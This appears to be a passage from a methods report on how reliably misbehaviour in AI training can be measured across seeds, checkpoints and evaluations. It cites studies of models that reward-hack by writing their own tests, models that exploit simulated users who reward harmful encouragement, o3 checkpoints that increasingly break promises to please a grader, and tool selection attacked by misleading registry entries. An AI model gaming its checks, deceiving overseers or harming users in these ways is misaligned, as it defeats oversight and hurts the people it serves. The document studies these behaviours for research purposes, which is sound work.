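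In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on programming problems where it could cheat by writing its own test function to get full marks. They used eight training recipes with ten seeds each, and recorded the first step at which at least half of the responses cheated. This step varied considerably between runs of the same recipe. When they split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five, the groups' medians differed by 23.5% on average.

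To avoid training the larger model so many times, Deng and colleagues fitted a simple simulator to ten runs of a smaller model. It tracks how likely the model is to cheat on each problem and how cheating on one problem spreads to others. Its predictions for the larger model missed the median by 11.3%. The ten smaller runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while each run of the larger model took about 49. Comparing the simulator's error with the difference between two groups of five runs somewhat favors the simulator, because chance affects both groups, whereas the simulator's forecast was fixed. Both models also came from the same family and trained on the same problems, so the method may not work as well on an unfamiliar kind of cheating.

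*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how a model picks up traits from a judge that only scores its answers. The training seed accounted for between 96% and 98% of the variation in how much of a trait the model picked up. Early results predicted the outcome poorly. A run's deviation from the average at step 32 explained less than a quarter of its deviation at step 80.

Repeating training in one set-up doesn't show what would happen in another. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 language models in three environments, with three seeds for each combination. Some simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. Larger models exploited these users less when playing a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more when acting as a general assistant giving advice (+0.81).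 Running more seeds in only one of these two environments would have made its trend look more certain without showing that the trend reversed in the other.

### Rates for one released model

Published misbehaviour rates usually describe a single model. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with results from 25 scenarios in which an AI agent could cheat. In tests of the finished models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%.

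These rates help someone choose between the two models if the scenarios resemble the intended use. They don't show how often the same training recipe would produce a model that cheats so rarely. If the team in the imagined example released its one honest model, a tracker could list a cheating rate near zero even though the recipe produced cheating models in seven runs out of ten. Running more scenarios would make the estimate of the released model's rate more precise, but it wouldn't provide any information about the other nine runs.

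Results from several evaluation seeds can validly be pooled when the model is frozen. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) tested language models that choose software tools from a public list to which strangers can add misleading entries. Each trial drew a new user request and ten rounds of new entries, and the model passed only if it chose a suitable tool every time. The researchers pooled 1,000 trials from five seeds and applied the Clopper-Pearson formula. Because they didn't retrain the model, the trials were independent draws from the same distribution.

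With 200 trials per seed and a success rate near 20%, chance alone should give the five seeds' success rates a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. Yeon and colleagues report an average standard deviation of 1.8 points across their main experiments, so there is no sign of extra variation between seeds.

The certificate is an upper bound on the success rate, so it can show that a model performs poorly but not that it is safe. In the main experiment, the model made every choice correctly in at most about 20% of trials, at 95% confidence. Approving a model for use would require a lower bound.

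### Checkpoints from a single run

When a company trains a large model only once, researchers can still compare checkpoints from different stages of the run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training, to see whether the model increasingly did what it believed its grader would reward.

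Researchers trained copies of an early and a late checkpoint on invented documents about what different people and systems want. One version of the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other version reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise not to use a certain tool, and later choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The late checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of episodes if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and in 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

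There is strong evidence that this model changed during training. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and with about 300 episodes behind each figure, chance variation between episodes can't explain the increase. On 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader also rose on average over the four checkpoints, while comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed little.

A steady rise in a model's preference for pleasing the grader across one run's checkpoints is much weaker evidence about other runs than about that run, because each checkpoint inherits the weights of the one before. If the model learned by chance that pleasing the grader raises its reward, every later checkpoint would carry what it learned. If the preference drifted at random, with each stage equally likely to raise or lower it, four checkpoints would still show an unbroken rise one time in eight, compared with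 one time in 24 for four independent measurements with no trend. The intervals that Højmark and colleagues report cover only variation among evaluation samples, not differences between training runs.

Results from other models help more here than further checkpoints of o3 would. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. On one coding habit, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Both changes match the direction of the change in o3, although training that deliberately rewards cheating may have a stronger effect than ordinary training.

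### What aviation guidance asks

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (2024), in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, treats the stability of training and the stability of the trained model as separate matters. It asks applicants to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, and mentions random initialization and changes in the training data as possible sources of instability. Under another objective, it asks them to verify that the trained model is stable, meaning that small disturbances to its inputs don't change its output too much in any of the conditions in which it will operate.

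The guidance doesn't specify a number of training runs. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later, so it gives no agreed way to show that a PPO pipeline is stable enough for an aircraft. The agency began turning its guidance into formal rules in November 2025, so applicants need to check its wording against the newer texts.
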